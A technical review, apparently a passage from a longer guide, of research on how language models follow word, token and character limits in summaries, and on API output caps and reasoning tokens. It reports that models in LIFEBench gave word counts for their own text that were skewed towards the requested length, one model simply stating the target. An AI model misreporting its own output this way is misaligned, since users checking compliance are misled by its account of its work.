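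Llama 3.1 was better at estimating words than tokens, and it also obeyed word limits better than token limits. The two Qwen3 models came closer to their targets in tokens, so the ranking of units depends partly on the model. Models can reliably write one, two or three sentences, as the near-perfect scores reported earlier show, but when the targets went up to 30 sentences, even the best of these three models got the number right less than half the time.

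A link between poor estimates and poor compliance doesn't prove that one causes the other, but the researchers' next experiment gives better evidence. They paused the model at the end of each sentence and inserted the true count so far. Qwen3-8B's average miss on word targets fell from 61 to 21 words, which suggests that inaccurate counting caused much of the error.

Larger models also miscount their own words. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models to write to a given length and then state how many words they had written. The models it describes tended to overshoot short limits while reporting too few words, and to undershoot long limits while reporting too many. In both cases, the reported count was closer to the requested length than the actual count was. GLM-4-9B, a small open model, gave the requested number as its count even when the text was a different length.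 A model's reported word count therefore can't be used to check whether it kept to the limit.

Models that fail in these ways may still contain information about length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for it in the internal values of open models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of values. The researchers had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models shorten single sentences and recorded these values at every step. They then trained a small separate network to predict the position of each output token from the values.

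Predictions of the position were most accurate when they used values from the second layer's attention component, which combines information from earlier tokens. For Llama-2-7B, these predictions reached an R² of 0.99, on a measure of fit that equals 1 when every prediction is right.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers multiplied the individual values most closely tied to position by various factors while the model was writing. Negative factors produced longer summaries, while positive factors produced shorter ones only when the prompt gave the length of the source sentence, the number of tokens to keep and the number to delete. Changing the values least related to position had little effect, so the position-related values probably help to control length rather than merely correlate with it.

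The two sets of findings are compatible. Moon's team studied compressed single sentences, and a position that is easy to read at the twentieth token may be less precise at the three-hundredth. A model can also track its position in tokens without knowing the number of words or being able to plan the remaining content to end at the required length.

### Larger models in 2025

In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested word limits because they wanted to relieve overloaded servers by asking for shorter answers. They had several models summarise each of 100 papers on internet measurement ten times at every target from 100 to 1,000 words, in steps of 50. They then took the median length of the 1,000 summaries for each model and target.

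GPT-4o's median lengths were closer to the targets than those of Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Within each family, the larger models generally came closer. Models from all three families followed word limits much better than token limits. For Gemma 3, changing "summarize in N words" to "summarize in exactly N words" brought the results noticeably closer to the target.

A median close to the target is weaker evidence than a high compliance rate, because half the summaries could be far too long and half far too short. Still, the test shows that long targets don't always cause the steep shortfall seen in Llama 3, whose summaries were already 15% short at 200 words.

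The same study measured how much length varies by chance when the prompt sets no limit. Gemma-3-27B wrote 100 summaries of each paper at a temperature of 0.3. Nearly all were between 25% shorter and 38% longer than the median length for the same paper. Adding "concise" to the prompt shortened the summaries considerably, but the researchers rejected it as a way to control length because they couldn't adjust how much it shortened them.

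Larger models also keep closer to the limit on short summaries. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (December 2025) compared summaries written under a 100-word limit and found that they ranged from one word to 904. It also reports that the larger models in the Qwen2.5 family produced summaries clustered around the limit, while the smaller models' summaries varied more widely in length.

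LIFEBench covers more models and a far wider range of lengths. It has 360 tasks in English and Chinese, of which 40 are summaries and the rest are questions, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task comes with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of limit: equal to, at most and at least. The score for an "equal to" limit depends on the relative error d = (L − T) ÷ T:

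score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short, or 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

A text scores 61 if it is 10% too short and 82 if it is 10% too long. The designers penalised short texts more heavily because a user can cut a long one.

| Model | Average error, "equal to" | Score, "equal to" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
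| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |

A model can satisfy an upper limit by writing very little, so high "at most" scores are weak evidence that it can control length. The "equal to" scores make ordinary summarisation look harder than it is, because they average over all ten lengths, and few people want a summary of 4,096 or 8,192 words. At 128 words or fewer, o3-mini scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, though 8 of the 26 models stayed below 60.

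The top three models on "equal to" limits are all reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's intermediate work and found that it drafted a reply, counted the words and revised the draft when the count was wrong. This avoids the problem of writing in a single pass, but counting word by word is only practical for short drafts. The method helped somewhat at 16 words and failed at the longest limits.

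Summarisation was the worst of LIFEBench's four task types for 19 of the 26 models, possibly because the source texts were 10,000 to 15,000 words long. In a separate test, the researchers cut the same texts to different lengths and asked the models to continue them, and 21 models kept to the length limit less well as the input grew. Retkowski and Waibel had found almost no effect of input length on Llama 3, but that model could take in only 8,192 tokens. They shortened any transcript that didn't fit, so they never tested inputs as long as LIFEBench's.

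GPT-4o, a large commercial model, also had trouble with token limits. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of LIFEBench with the limits in tokens. GPT-4o's average error on "equal to" limits was 74%, compared with 31% in the original. The direction of the error also seems to have changed. With word limits, GPT-4o scored much better on "at most" than on "at least", which suggests it tended to write too little. With token limits, it scored 77.9 on "at most" and 98.5 on "at least", so it tended to write too much, as Llama 3 had.

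### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, though on answers to questions and not on summaries. Neither covers models released after that summer.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (June 2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues asked 13 models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", Claude Opus 4.8 got the number right 82.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off) 62.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55.0%. Two Gemini models scored below 10%, but the program that saved their replies may have been at fault, and the researchers left both models out of the main results.

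Models therefore still couldn't reliably write to an exact count of even a dozen words in mid-2026, at least without reasoning. But the average error across the eleven other models was only 0.71 words. When the researchers asked six of the models for anything from 8 to 12 words, 89.4% of the answers complied, compared with about 47% when they asked the same models for an exact count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the range every time. Most readers of a summary would never notice a difference of a few words.

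The wording of the limit also affected compliance. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" means the same as "Answer using exactly N words", but compliance across the eleven models fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. In a test of nine models, the positive instruction "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" also lowered compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7%. The short, direct version worked best of the four wordings in that test.

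Lengths closer to those of real summaries appear in the second study. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with limits from 50 to 1,000 words. They ran the models in July and August and repeated each question five times. These are the average word counts for five of the models:

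| Model | Limit 50 | Limit 100 | Limit 200 | Limit 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

None of the eight models exceeded a limit on average, although individual answers may have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3 came within 6% of every limit up to 200 words, while Grok 4 used little more than half of the 200 words allowed. Of these three, only Claude and Kimi would suit someone with a fixed space to fill.

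The models also seem to have treated the limit as a suggested length. GPT-4o averaged 268 words with no limit but wrote 504 with a limit of 1,000. All eight models wrote more under the 1,000-word limit than with none, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, so a generous maximum can make a text longer.

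## Ways to reach an exact length

Most people who use a chat model can't retrain it, but they can change the length given in the prompt, ask for several summaries and keep one, or send a summary back with a note of its length. Retkowski and Waibel tested all three methods on Llama 3, with the same transcripts and targets as in the results above. Other researchers have had models write a count alongside the text.

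### Asking for a different number

Llama 3 kept to word limits far better than to character limits, so the researchers converted character targets into words. The model's earlier summaries averaged 6.31 characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, which gives

words to request = target characters ÷ 6.31

For 150 characters the result is 23.8, so the prompt asks for 24 words. The formula for tokens is

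words to request = target tokens × 0.798

which turns 50 tokens into 40 words. (The paper describes 0.798 as the number of tokens per word, but its own results show that it is the number of words per token. The 50-word summaries averaged 63.4 tokens, or 0.79 words per token. Anyone who divided by the factor would ask for 63 words instead of 40.)

| Target | Request | Average result | On target, plain prompt | On target, converted |
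|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 characters | 24 words | 162 characters | 7.0% | 52.1% |
| 300 characters | 48 words | 293 characters | 23.8% | 66.2% |
| 500 characters | 79 words | 482 characters | 26.4% | 61.6% |
| 50 tokens | 40 words | 52 tokens | 0.8% | 51.8% |
| 100 tokens | 80 words | 92 tokens | 8.1% | 47.5% |
| 200 tokens | 160 words | 169 tokens | 24.1% | 26.9% |

The 24-word summaries came out slightly too long because words in very short summaries are longer, averaging about 6.7 characters. Asking for 22 or 23 words would probably have worked better. For the 200-token target, converting to words hardly helped because Llama 3 tends to stop early when asked for 160 words. The same conversion factors also worked on CNN/DailyMail articles, where compliance with a 150-character target rose from 24.0% to 65.6%.

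The tendency to stop early can be corrected too. Retkowski and Waibel had Llama 3 write summaries with random targets between 25 and 300 words and fitted a cubic curve to the results:

words to request = 23.79 + 0.000043W + 0.01226W² − 0.000033W³

where W is the length wanted. For 200 words, the terms are 23.79 + 0.01 + 490.4 − 264, so the prompt asks for 250.

| Length wanted | Request | Average before | Average after | On target before | On target after |
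|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 50 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 100 words | 113 | 97.9 | 107.3 | 84.0% | 61.7% |
| 150 words | 188 | 136.9 | 164.4 | 55.6% | 49.3% |
| 200 words | 250 | 169.8 | 209.3 | 26.8% | 49.5% |

The curve helped only at 200 words. The 100-word summaries were already about the right length, and the adjustment made them too long. It overcorrected at 150 words, where interpolating between the two averages suggests that requesting about 168 words would have been right. The researchers suggest adjusting the target only where a model clearly falls short.

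Half the summaries still missed the 200-word target. The adjusted lengths had a standard deviation of 30 words. If they follow a bell curve, only about half would fall within 20 words of the target, even if the average were exactly 200. Changing the request shifts the average but doesn't change this spread.

Combining the two corrections can also reduce compliance. For a target of 150 characters, the conversion gives 24 words and the curve then raises the request to 30. Compliance was 4.3%, lower than with no correction. The curve is also specific to Llama 3. Mistral-Nemo usually wrote too much when asked for 50 words, and Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had to ask their models for 25 words to get about 50.

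### Keeping the closest of several summaries

Because length varies randomly between summaries, a program can have the model write several from the same prompt and keep the one closest to the target length. With three summaries, compliance at 50 words rose from 80.0% to 98.4%. At 200 words, it rose from 28.7% to 53.1% with three summaries and to 74.2% with eight.

Those gains are smaller than they would be if every summary had an independent 28.7% chance of complying. In that case, at least one of eight summaries would comply 93% of the time (1 − 0.713⁸). The shortfall implies that the chance varies between transcripts. For some transcripts, the model repeatedly writes summaries of the wrong length, and more attempts help little.

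Sampling helps even less when almost every summary misses the target in the same direction. With a 50-token target, the best of eight summaries complied only 5.4% of the time. Sampling works better after the request is corrected. At 200 words, combining the cubic adjustment with the best of three summaries gave 83.2% compliance, compared with about 50% for either alone.

### Sending the summary back

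In early 2023, Wang, Liang and colleagues tried the simplest kind of revision in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Summarization via Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for Chinese or German summaries of English texts, then followed up with a request such as "Please make the Chinese summary shorter." They used only 50 texts from each test set because they entered the prompts by hand on the ChatGPT website.

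On news articles, the follow-up cut ChatGPT's average summary from 183.7 tokens to 66.4 and raised ROUGE-1 from 14.2 to 22.1. GPT-4's summaries shrank from 227.1 tokens to 102.2. Both models' summaries were still far longer than the reference summaries, which averaged 36.1 tokens. The size of the reduction was also unpredictable. ChatGPT's Chinese news summaries shrank by 64%, but its German dialogue summaries shrank by only 44%.

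The higher ROUGE scores did not consistently come with better ratings. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge the dialogue summaries. It rated ChatGPT's first Chinese summaries 70 out of 100 for consistency with the source and the shortened versions 58. Relevance scores barely changed. The judge may be biased towards longer summaries, so this is only weak evidence that shortening made the summaries worse.

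In Retkowski and Waibel's method, a program measures the summary and sends it back to the model if it misses the target length by more than 10%. The model receives the source text, its latest summary and the target, and writes a new version. This repeats until the summary complies or reaches the maximum number of revisions.

| Target | One summary | Best of 3 | Best of 8 | Up to 1 revision | Up to 5 revisions |
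|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 80.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| 200 words | 28.7% | 53.1% | 74.2% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| 150 characters | 7.2% | 17.4% | 33.4% | 18.5% | 61.7% |
| 50 tokens | 0.7% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 8.6% | 63.3% |

Revision also takes fewer calls than it might seem, because summaries that already comply need no further calls. At 200 words, 72.5% of the summaries needed a first revision, 43.5% a second, 24.7% a third, 15.3% a fourth and 10.2% a fifth. Including the original call, this averages about 2.7 calls per summary, and compliance is much better than with the best of eight samples. The disadvantage is delay, because each revision has to wait for the one before it, while a program can request eight samples at once.

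Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used a similar loop with four much larger open models to summarise 200 Guardian science articles, aiming for 10% of each article's length. They told the model the draft's word count, the target and the difference. They then asked it to make cuts "while keeping the most important information" or invited it to add details, without naming any.

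The model sees its previous drafts for up to five attempts. If it still misses the target length, the program starts a new conversation with a lower word limit in the opening prompt. Only 4 of the 800 summaries were still outside the 10% tolerance after 100 attempts, and those were within 17% of the target.

| Model | First drafts within 10% of target | Typical first draft, share of target | Average attempts |
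|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.43 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.80 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.11 |

The opening prompt asked for "at most" the target number of words, so even a very short draft complied, and the low first-draft figures don't show that the models failed to follow instructions. Qwen3-235B's average is high because a few articles took very many attempts.

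### Combining the methods

The methods work best together when each corrects a different kind of error. Word conversion brings the average length close to the target, sampling makes use of the remaining variation in length, and revision corrects summaries that still miss. In the table below, "best of 3" means that the program kept whichever of three summaries was closest to the target length.

| Method | 150 characters | 300 characters | 500 characters | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
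|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.0% | 23.8% | 26.4% | 0.8% | 24.1% |
| Word conversion | 52.1% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 51.8% | 26.9% |
| Conversion, best of 3 | 83.7% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 84.4% | 49.9% |
| Conversion, best of 3, one revision | 90.1% | 95.6% | 93.7% | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Conversion, cubic adjustment, best of 3 | 10.8% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| Best of 3, then up to 5 revisions, each the best of 3 | 91.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.8% | 99.3% |

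The last method can generate up to 18 summaries to produce one. At 150 characters, adding a revision to conversion and sampling raised compliance from 83.7% to 90.1%, but the average miss grew from 8.6 to 10.1 characters, so some revisions must have made a near miss much worse. A program could avoid this by keeping the earlier version whenever it is closer to the target length.

These procedures did not noticeably reduce quality. On CNN/DailyMail, with character targets, ROUGE-1 was 28.6 for the plain prompt and 30.1 for the combination of conversion, sampling and one revision. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the word-converted summaries to the plain ones in 61.9% of pairs. The rate was 50.3% for sampling, 50.8% for revision and 53.5% for the cubic adjustment. To limit the effect of length on the judge, the researchers picked the pairs with the smallest differences in length. The test therefore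 leaves out most of the summaries whose length changed substantially, which would be the most likely to lose quality.

Castle, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) gave the combined method a harder test in *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models*. They used Llama 3.1 with word conversion, three samples and up to three revisions, and counted a summary as correct only if its length was within 10 characters of the reference's. The method succeeded for 84.2% of XSum articles, 59.7% of CNN/DailyMail articles and 22.9% of scientific papers, compared with 48.4%, 11.1% and 3.7% for a plain prompt to GPT-4o-mini.

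The drop on longer summaries is partly due to the setup. The program stopped revising once a summary was within 10% of the target. Ten percent is about 12 characters for a typical XSum reference but 97 for a paper's abstract, so the program accepted many abstracts that the final test marked as wrong. A tighter threshold would probably have improved the score but required more calls.

Castle and colleagues propose another solution, which requires a diffusion language model, a different kind of model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. Before each decision, their program estimates the summary's final length by adding the characters already written to the number expected in the remaining blanks. It then inserts or removes blanks to bring the length closer to the target. In each of the three test sets, at least 98.3% of the summaries were within 10 characters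 of the target. Two people rated 50 of the news summaries about as highly as those from the combined method (4.27 against 4.32 out of 5). For papers, the new method took over 20 seconds per summary, compared with 13 for the combined method.

### Counting while writing

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, put the count into the text itself. Their prompt tells the model to write a descending number before each word and stop at zero. A five-word headline would look like this:

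`<5>Council <4>approves <3>new <2>flood <1>barrier. <0>`

The prompt forbids skipping a countdown number, repeating one or writing one without a word, and shows examples of these mistakes. A program then removes the countdown numbers. The model only has to lower the last number by one each time, so it doesn't need to track how much it has written.

The paper's abstract reports that exact compliance for GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, rose from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, a set of 175 general instructions with length limits. But the detailed results give a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%. In those results, a model judge's average quality score also fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10.

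The method did better on summaries. With it, GPT-4.1 matched the reference summary's word count exactly for 96% of XSum articles. Xie and Lee give two figures for the plain prompt, 72.3% and 30.4%. The lower figure, reported with an average miss of about one word, is more plausible. The higher one is reported with an average error of 27%, which would mean that the summaries that missed the target were off by nearly their whole intended length.

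The countdown lowered GPT-4.1's ROUGE-1 score on XSum only from 25.5 to 24.6, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's from 24.8 to 17.6. Some outputs also ran far too long. With a 50-word target, Qwen3-8B hit the exact length 90.8% of the time, up from 5.0%, but its average miss grew from 7 words to 111. The 9% of summaries that failed must have missed by about 1,200 words on average. Another model, o4-mini, sometimes refused to continue after the first few markers.

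Writing a free draft before the countdown version, in the same reply, recovered the lost quality. On MT-Bench-LI, GPT-4.1's score rose to 5.33, above its score with the plain prompt, with 66.9% exact compliance. Repeated rewriting with all earlier drafts in view gave about the same compliance and a higher score of 5.78, but took more than eight extra calls per answer.

Xie and Lee chose visible markers because they believed models can't keep a reliable internal count. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) qualifies that explanation by identifying three attention heads, parts of a model's attention component, that read a target length and track how much of it remains.

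Xiao and colleagues inserted a running count after each sentence, which interrupts the text less than an earlier method that inserts counts inside sentences. Their method raised the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within 10 words of the target from 6.1% to 47.5%, and a model judge's quality score barely changed (4.95 to 4.93 out of 5). The earlier method scored 4.62 and met the length target less often. However, a program has to pause the model and add text to an unfinished reply, which many hosted services don't allow.

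In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) separate the counting from the finished text. In their main prompt, they ask the model to write a numbered list of words up to the target, then put the same words into a paragraph. In a second version, they ask for an outline and a draft before the count. They tested both against two plain prompts on six models, with targets from 20 to 5,000 words and five attempts at each.

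| Model | Average error, better plain prompt | Numbered words | Outline and draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0% | 29.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% | 40.2% |

One of the two versions beat both plain prompts for four of the six models, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 1.7 points is well within the variation between its 40 runs. All the summaries were of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other texts. When the researchers asked for stories instead, the plain prompt was more accurate for five of the six models.

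A model judge rated the summaries from the numbered-words prompt higher for relevance (0.87 against 0.71 for the better plain prompt) and about the same for correctness. Akinfaderin and colleagues measured token use and running time on a seventh model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where their approach used 2% more tokens, took 57% longer and was no more accurate. The token figure probably includes the long letter, which would hide most of the increase in output.

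### Costs compared

| Method | Calls per summary | Extra text | Effect on quality in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word conversion | 1 | None | Preferred by the judge |
| Cubic adjustment | 1 | None | About even |
| Best of n samples | n summaries | n − 1 discarded summaries | About even |
| Measured revision | 1, plus 1 per revision | A new summary each time; the model rereads the source | About even |
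| "Make it shorter" | 2 | A second summary | ROUGE higher, judge's ratings often lower |
| Countdown | 1 | A marker for every word | From a small loss to a large one, depending on the model |
| Draft, then countdown | 1 | A draft and the markers | Higher on general instructions |
| Running count | 1, with pauses | A short note after each sentence | Almost unchanged |
| Plan-and-Write | 1 | A numbered copy of the summary | Mostly higher, on one document |

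For a summary of about 50 words, a plain request is usually enough, with one revision if the length is off. For a character limit, converting the limit to words is the obvious first step because it adds no overhead. The countdown makes sense only when the exact word count matters more than the quality of the writing, and its output needs checking for text that fails to stop.

### What extra attempts do to a comparison

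These methods can reverse the ranking of two models. At 200 words, Llama 3.1 complied with 67.2% of requests in a single pass, and the older Llama 3 with about 28%. Llama 3 reached 74.2% with the best of eight samples and 92.8% with up to five revisions. Comparing either figure with Llama 3.1's single-pass result would make the older model look better at following length instructions, although the improvement comes from the program that counts the words and triggers retries.

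A target length can also help a system by giving it information that a real user would not have. In the test by Castle and colleagues, the prompted systems received the length of each reference summary. The fine-tuned BART received no target and missed the reference length by an average of 105 characters, so its length score does not measure how well it follows instructions. It still had the highest ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, at 44.1 against 39.9 for the combined method.

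Extra attempts can also make a comparison fairer, if every system gets them. Zarei and colleagues revised the summaries from all four models to the same length before asking model judges to compare them. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. After revision it won 57%, and the average length difference between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

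The models still received unequal help, since GLM-4.5-Air needed more than three times as many attempts as GPT-OSS-120b. The researchers found almost no correlation between the number of attempts on an article and the judges' preferences (an average of 0.03). But the corrected summaries don't show what a user would get from a single request. GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were typically less than a quarter of the intended length. A comparison therefore also needs to report the first-draft results, the number of samples, the maximum number of revisions and the tolerance.

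A fine-tuned summariser can use only some of the same help. BART can generate several candidates for a program to choose from by length, but it can't act on a message that its summary is 12 words too long. The closest match is to allow both systems the same number of samples and report any revised summaries separately.

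## Setting the output token cap

A length instruction is part of the prompt, so the model can take it into account as it writes. An output token cap is a separate setting in the API request. The provider's servers stop the model once it has generated that many tokens, even in the middle of a word. A lower cap makes a summary shorter but not more concise, because the model writes the same opening and is cut off sooner.

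Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, describes the cap as "a hard cutoff enforced by the infrastructure". A developer who wants the model to plan for the limit also has to state it in the prompt. A help page from OpenAI suggests wording such as "No more than 100 tokens", but models tend to follow token limits poorly, so a word limit usually works better.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a partial exception, a feature that gives Claude a running count of the tokens it has left, which Claude uses to pace its work. In late 2026 the feature is in beta on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models. It is intended for long jobs with many steps, and the smallest budget, 20,000 tokens or about 16,000 English words, is too large for fitting a summary into 100 words. The budget is also advisory, and the ordinary cap still applies.

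According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, instead receive the size of their context window, the total amount of text (prompt and reply together) that a model can handle at once. For both models that is 200,000 tokens, whatever the output cap.

### What truncation looks like

A post on Google's developer forum, *Incomplete text output*, shows a typical case, in which a reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with "The root cause is inconsis".

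A summary that the cap cuts off mid-word is easy to spot, but one cut off after the second of three sentences looks like a finished two-sentence summary. A field returned with the text gives the reason the model stopped, so checking it shows whether the cap cut the summary short. The table lists the names that OpenAI, Anthropic (in *Handling stop reasons*) and Google use for this field and related settings.

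| Service | Cap | Sign that the reply reached it | Count of hidden reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | `max_output_tokens` | status `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` | in `output_tokens_details` |
| Anthropic, Messages API | `max_tokens` | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` |
| Google, Interactions API | `max_output_tokens` | status `incomplete` | `total_thought_tokens` |
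| Google, generateContent API | `maxOutputTokens` | `finishReason` is `MAX_TOKENS` | `thoughtsTokenCount` |

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API uses `max_completion_tokens` for reasoning models and `max_tokens` for earlier ones.

None of these systems returns an error when the cap truncates a summary, so a program that checks only for errors will save the partial summary as if it were complete. The status field has also been wrong at least once. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a forum post from September 2025, a user set a cap of 200 tokens and received a truncated reply marked as complete. Comparing the number of output tokens with the cap is a simple second check.

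Anthropic's sample code completes a summary cut off by the cap by sending the partial text back, asking Claude to continue, and joining the pieces. That is fine for a reader who just wants the whole summary. In an experiment, it is cleaner to rerun the request with a higher cap, so that every summary comes from a single reply.

A stop sequence is another way to halt a model from outside the prompt. The program specifies a string, and the model stops when it produces that string. OpenAI's help page gives the example of "6.", which ends a numbered list after the fifth item. This suits lists better than a token cap because the cut comes between items. However, "6." would also stop a summary in the middle of "6.5%".

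### Working out a cap

When Retkowski and Waibel asked Llama 3 for three sentences, the summaries averaged 91.5 words, or 111.3 tokens (1.22 tokens per word). At that rate, a cap of 100 tokens leaves room for about 82 words, so a typical summary would lose its last nine or ten. Raising the cap to the average of 111 tokens would still cut off roughly half the summaries.

A cap therefore needs a margin for variation in length. One way to set it is

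cap = tokens per word × (average words + 3 × standard deviation)

For a 50-word target, Llama 3 used 1.28 tokens per word. With an ordinary prompt at a temperature of 0.7, its summaries averaged 52.7 words, with a standard deviation of 16.6. The formula therefore gives a cap of 1.28 × (52.7 + 3 × 16.6), or 131 tokens. Converting 50 words directly into tokens would have given a cap of 64.

Retkowski and Waibel also measured token counts for requests without a number, and the same margin gives these caps:

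| Request | Average tokens | Standard deviation | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" summary | 155 | 53 | 314 |
| no length given | 197 | 71 | 411 |
| "long" summary | 409 | 102 | 715 |

Most of the caps are about twice the average, so doubling the expected number of tokens is a reasonable shortcut. For English, that means about 2.6 tokens per requested word (2 × 1.3), or 260 tokens for a 100-word summary. A few summaries will still exceed the cap, since lengths have a long upper tail, but most of those would be far too long anyway, and a cap is useful for stopping them.

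There is little reason to set a tighter limit. Providers charge for the tokens a model generates, so a generous cap costs nothing extra when the model finishes the summary before reaching it.

### Why tokens per word vary

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses a fixed vocabulary that its designers usually build from a large sample of text. They start with single characters or bytes, join the pair that most often occurs together into a new unit, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words in the sample become single tokens, while rare names and technical terms are split into several.

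A language with little text in the tokenizer's training sample gets fewer whole-word tokens, so its words take more tokens each. Spelling conventions also affect the count. In German, "Hochwasserschutzanlage" (a flood defence) is one word but will probably take several tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so its ratio of tokens to words depends on how the text is divided into words.

The ratio of tokens to words varies even within one language and one tokenizer. For Llama 3, it fell from 1.28 in 50-word summaries to 1.21 in 200-word summaries, because the shorter ones used longer words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of 75 words per 100 tokens, or 1.33 tokens per word. Some of the difference between this and the Llama 3 figures may come from different ways of counting words.

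For any other language or model, it is safest to run the model's own tokenizer on a few dozen summaries of the kind wanted. OpenAI offers a program called tiktoken for this.

### Reasoning tokens

All these caps are sized for the summary alone. Most leading models of late 2026 can reason before they answer, and the user usually sees only a condensed version of that reasoning or none of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all count the hidden reasoning tokens towards the cap and charge for them as output.

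In a sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of Claude's 348 output tokens were reasoning, leaving about 36 for the visible reply. A cap of 131 tokens, enough for a 50-word summary in the calculation above, would have stopped Claude before it began the reply.

In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, another post on Google's forum, a user set a cap of 100 tokens and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to stress the importance of API compliance. The reply contained no text, and its finish reason was `MAX_TOKENS`.

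OpenAI's models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting once developers know how many their prompts need. An example on its help page about response length leaves much less room, with a cap of 120 tokens for a GPT-5 summary of about 80 words. At Llama 3's ratio of tokens to words, the summary alone needs about 102 tokens, which leaves 18 for any reasoning or extra words.

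With a reasoning model, the cap has to cover both parts:

cap = allowance for reasoning + 2.6 × words requested

For an 80-word summary and OpenAI's starting allowance, this gives a cap of 25,000 + 208 tokens. The visible text accounts for less than 1% of the total, so a cap of this size can't control the summary's length. The prompt has to do that, and the cap serves only to stop a request that has gone badly wrong.

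Switching reasoning off would make the simpler calculation work again, but many current models don't allow it. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, developers can't choose `none` as the level of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a developer disables thinking, according to Anthropic, although Sonnet 5.5 has another setting that skips the reasoning at the start of a reply. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no reasoning setting below `low`.

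### Effort and verbosity

Developers can reduce the amount of reasoning with a setting that OpenAI and Anthropic call effort and Google calls the thinking level. Summarising a short article seldom needs long deliberation, so a low setting is a sensible first choice. Google recommends lowering the thinking level rather than setting a small cap, because this saves time and money without cutting off the reply.

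Effort is a much looser control than a cap. Anthropic says it is soft guidance and doesn't guarantee a token count, and Claude determines for each request whether to reason at all. At `low`, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, while at `high` and above, it is more likely to use up the cap. Gemini can exceed even Google's older `thinkingBudget`, which is set as a number of tokens.

Defaults also differ between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to `medium`, and most other Claude models to `high`. A cap that worked with one model may therefore fail with another, even with the same prompt and source.

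OpenAI introduced a separate verbosity setting with GPT-5. It can be `low`, `medium` or `high`, and affects how much detail the visible answer contains. OpenAI notes that it sets no hard limit, so it is more like asking for a "short" or "long" summary than asking for a number of words.

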